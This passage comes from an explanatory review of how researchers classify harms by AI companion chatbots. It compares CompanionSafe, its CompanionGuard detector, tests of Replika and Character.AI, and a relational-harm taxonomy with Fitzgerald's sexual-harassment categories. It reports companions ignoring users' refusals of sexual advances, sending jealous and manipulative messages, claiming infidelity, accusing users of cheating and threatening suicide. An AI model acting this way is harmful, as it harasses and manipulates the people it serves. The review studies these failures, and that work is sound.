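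Liao and colleagues kept all 13 categories for CompanionSafe but rewrote the definitions. Under their definition, an AI commits sexual misconduct if it "makes unwanted sexual remarks or advances, persists after the user expresses discomfort", has sexual conversations involving minors, produces sexually explicit or exploitative material, or encourages or trivialises coercive sex.

A single failure rate doesn't show whether a chatbot stops when the user objects. Suppose two chatbots each make a sexual advance in 10 of 100 conversations, but the first always stops when the user objects and the second ignores every objection. Both have a failure rate of 10 percent, although the second is plainly worse.

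Merging the cases also hides differences in whose wishes matter and who is harmed. An adult's wishes determine whether an advance is harassment, but a child's apparent enthusiasm is irrelevant. A chatbot that tells a man to ignore his girlfriend's refusal has not harassed him, but it may have endangered her.

Liao and colleagues could separate some of these cases without new data. They divided sexual misconduct into seven behaviours and built each simulated conversation around one of them, so they could report a failure rate for each behaviour.

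### What CompanionSafe measured

For each of the 13 categories, Liao and colleagues created 100 fictional users with traits such as age, occupation, mood and social support. They gave each user a matching companion and a situation designed to test one harmful behaviour, which produced 1,300 settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, and ten models took turns as the companion, in conversations with one, three, five or seven companion replies. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had behaved harmfully. On a sample of 390 conversations, its judgements agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.95).

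The average failure rate rose with the number of replies, from 9.80 percent with one reply to 19.71 percent with three, 25.08 percent with five and 28.14 percent with seven. Across the four lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.8 percent of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43.2 percent.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the simulated user pressed for the harmful behaviour. They also depended heavily on which model played the user. In a trial with 130 settings and three companion models, the failure rate was 5.1 percent with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it provoked the most failures, which helps to find weaknesses but makes the results useless for estimating how often real users encounter them.

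For sexual misconduct, the benchmark also cannot show that anyone experienced harassment, only that a model ignores a written refusal. A simulated user can write "stop", but it is trying to provoke the advance, and no person is there to find the advance offensive.

The five models with the lowest overall failure rates failed on average in 6.4 percent of conversations across nine categories that include sexual misconduct, compared with 9.5 percent for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, failed in 27 percent of the infidelity conversations. One likely reason is that a character can admit to a crush on someone else without breaking the usual rules about sexual or violent content.

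Liao and colleagues also trained a detector, CompanionGuard, on the failures. They compared it with six other models on conversations that were not in its training data. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

| Detector | Sexual misconduct | Infidelity | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 63.6 | 76.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
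| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.0 | 80.8 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.3 | 81.2 | 30.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 44.4 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three are general safety filters, and they performed poorly even when their instructions included the companion-specific definitions. An app that relied on one of them would probably miss much of the unwanted sexual attention.

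The scores for sexual misconduct seem to depend on very few examples, however. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (all detections + all true cases)

Every score in that column reduces to a small fraction, such as 16/21 for Claude Sonnet 5. If 16 and 21 are the actual counts, the detector correctly found eight of at most 13 cases in the test. One more correct answer could then change a score by several points.

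CompanionGuard also did much worse on real conversations. Its F1 averaged over all the categories was 68.3 on simulated conversations and 19.1 on CompanionHarm, which uses the same 13 behaviours. Its accuracy on CompanionHarm was 73.5 percent, but a detector that labelled everything safe would have scored 69.8 percent. Either real harm looks different from simulated harm, or the two groups of researchers apply the definitions differently. Either explanation is a reason to be careful with automatic counts of harassment.

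### Tests on the apps themselves

CompanionSafe tested language models that were playing a character. A commercial app may add its own instructions, filters and memory, so the same model could behave differently there.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika. They judged each reply by considering the persona's previous message and the wider situation, because validation can help one person and endanger another. This approach suits harassment because a narrated hug means something different after "I missed you" than after "leave me alone". Human and model labels matched exactly for 84 percent of Replika's replies and 72 percent of the personas' messages, though these figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

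A second test of real apps, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), had personas in crisis talk to Replika and three Character.AI characters: a bully, a friend and a therapist. The researchers counted a conversation as highly harmful if it contained at least five warning signs. Depending on the persona and the app, 30 to 100 percent of conversations met that standard at the earlier stage of the crisis, and 70 to 100 percent at the later stage. Each combination had only ten trials, so a single conversation changes a rate by ten percentage points.

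In this test, which did not concern sexual harassment, the relationship label on a character did not control what it wrote. For two of the personas, the friend and the therapist reached 100 percent at the later stage, as did the bully. Replika users who chose "brother" and still received advances had a similar experience.

Two other schemes from 2026 use familiar words in different senses. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, takes its risk categories from OpenAI's moderation system, where "harassment" means abuse or threats and "sex" means content intended to arouse, whether or not the user wanted it. A polite but unwanted request for a date fits neither category. The study's separate list of character roles would be more useful for coding harassment. It defines a supportive friend as offering non-romantic care, so a coder could record flirting by that character as a departure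 from its role.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) uses 368 prompts to test 31 companionship behaviours. It rates each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Maintaining a boundary here means limiting how far the model encourages an emotional bond. A warm reply can fail to do this even when the user welcomes it, so a low score for boundary maintenance would not be evidence of harassment.

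### A taxonomy of relational risks

Nguyen and colleagues separated how people rely on a companion from the resulting harms. Their taxonomy has 14 codes for emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether a feeling is justified, and 35 for relational harm. The harms concern the individual, a particular relationship or the person's wider social life.

Five annotators applied the coding scheme to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of overreliance in 63.2 percent of the conversations and relational harm in 10.5 percent (12 conversations). The harm had to arise from the chatbot or the user's relationship with it, so sadness about a divorce did not count merely because the user told the chatbot about it.

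Nguyen and colleagues code the user's experience, whereas Zhang and colleagues code the chatbot's behaviour. For example, one man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. Nguyen and colleagues coded the man's distress, while Zhang and colleagues would probably label the reply as disregard.

"Boundary violation" is one of the individual harms, alongside anger, loneliness and loss of autonomy. The annotators used this code only once, but that count may understate how often companions cross users' limits, because the study excluded conversations that consisted only of role-play, where many of the reported advances occur. Users who delete the app after an advance also leave no reaction in the conversation to code.

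Nguyen and colleagues built their list of harms by searching research on friendship, romance, therapy and other relationships. They excluded research on workplaces because companions do not usually play workplace roles. This is reasonable for a study of companionship, but it also excluded the research behind Fitzgerald's categories. None of the 22 harms the annotators found is specifically sexual.

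### Jealousy, infidelity and quarrels

Companions can violate a relationship's limits without doing anything sexual. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose companion acted suspicious when she mentioned her boyfriend. She began calling him "my boy best friend", and the companion responded slightly better. When she visited her boyfriend, it sent messages to her phone asking why she was with someone else and claiming, "I could be better."

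That last message would look like a romantic advance if it came from a colleague. But this woman had chosen a romance with the companion, and she disliked its jealousy. The category of unwanted sexual attention is therefore a weak fit, while manipulation describes the pressure well.

The schemes treat infidelity by the chatbot differently from accusations that the user is unfaithful. In the taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues, infidelity means the chatbot seems to cheat on the user. One person was hurt when Replika described sex with others and called it "worth it!" In Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion playing a professor accused a user playing his student of infidelity. While she tried to follow his lecture, he became obsessed with the male student beside her. Chen and Hiniker call this baiting because it drew her into defending herself repeatedly.

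The next table compares the labels that four schemes would most likely give to six cases, based on the published definitions and the names of the codes.

| Case | Fitzgerald | Zhang and colleagues | *AICompanionBench* | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion apologises for sexual remarks, then starts again | Unwanted sexual attention | Sexual misconduct | Sexual behaviour | Boundary violation |
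| An adult enjoys erotic talk with Replika | None | None | Sexual behaviour | None |
| A companion orders a woman to change her dress | Gender harassment | Control | Control | Loss of autonomy, if she obeys |
| A companion sends jealous messages during a visit to a boyfriend | None | Manipulation | Manipulation | Negative emotions |
| Replika says that it had sex with someone else | None | Infidelity | No clear label | Erosion of trust |
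| A companion keeps accusing a woman of infidelity | None | Manipulation | Manipulation | Stress from conflict |

Fitzgerald's categories don't cover the last three cases, or a suicide threat made to stop a user leaving. This is a fault only if someone presents the categories as a complete list of what companion chatbots do wrong. People would not normally call a jealous boyfriend a sexual harasser, and research on abusive relationships is a better source of categories for his behaviour.

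The newer schemes can also count ordinary drama as harm. In CompanionSafe, a companion fails the infidelity test if it expresses love for someone else, whether or not the user minds. A user who asked for a soap opera storyline may enjoy the affair. Fitzgerald's appraisal rule, which excludes experiences the target enjoys, would improve the infidelity category as much as the sexual one.

### Where Fitzgerald's scheme is stronger

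Researchers have used the SEQ to ask about supervisors, co-workers, clients and customers. With a chatbot version, they could test whether people who refuse a companion's advance receive another one more often than people who refuse a colleague's. They would have to account for differences in how long and how often people talk to companions and colleagues. *AICompanionBench*'s "sexual behavior" category cannot be used for this comparison because it includes sexual conversations that people enjoyed, which workplace surveys do not count.

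Researchers have also tested Fitzgerald's structure in ways they have not tested the companion schemes. They have used factor analysis in several countries to check whether reports of her three kinds of harassment form separate groups, with mixed results. The companion studies instead report whether coders agree on labels, which does not show that the labels describe distinct patterns. For example, Zhang and colleagues separate control from manipulation because control is open and manipulation is subtle. If users who report one nearly always report the other, researchers might do better to merge them, as Fitzgerald's group merged bribes and threats.

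Researchers also have better evidence about the effects of workplace harassment than about the effects of chatbot behaviour. Fitzgerald's group linked harassment scores to job satisfaction and health. Zhang and colleagues did not study the consequences of Replika's behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues found harm in only 12 conversations, using the same text to identify both the reliance and the harm. Researchers could survey companion users about which of the 13 behaviours they had experienced and, separately, about their sleep, mood and loneliness. The results would help establish whether a companion's jealousy is as damaging as its unwanted advances.
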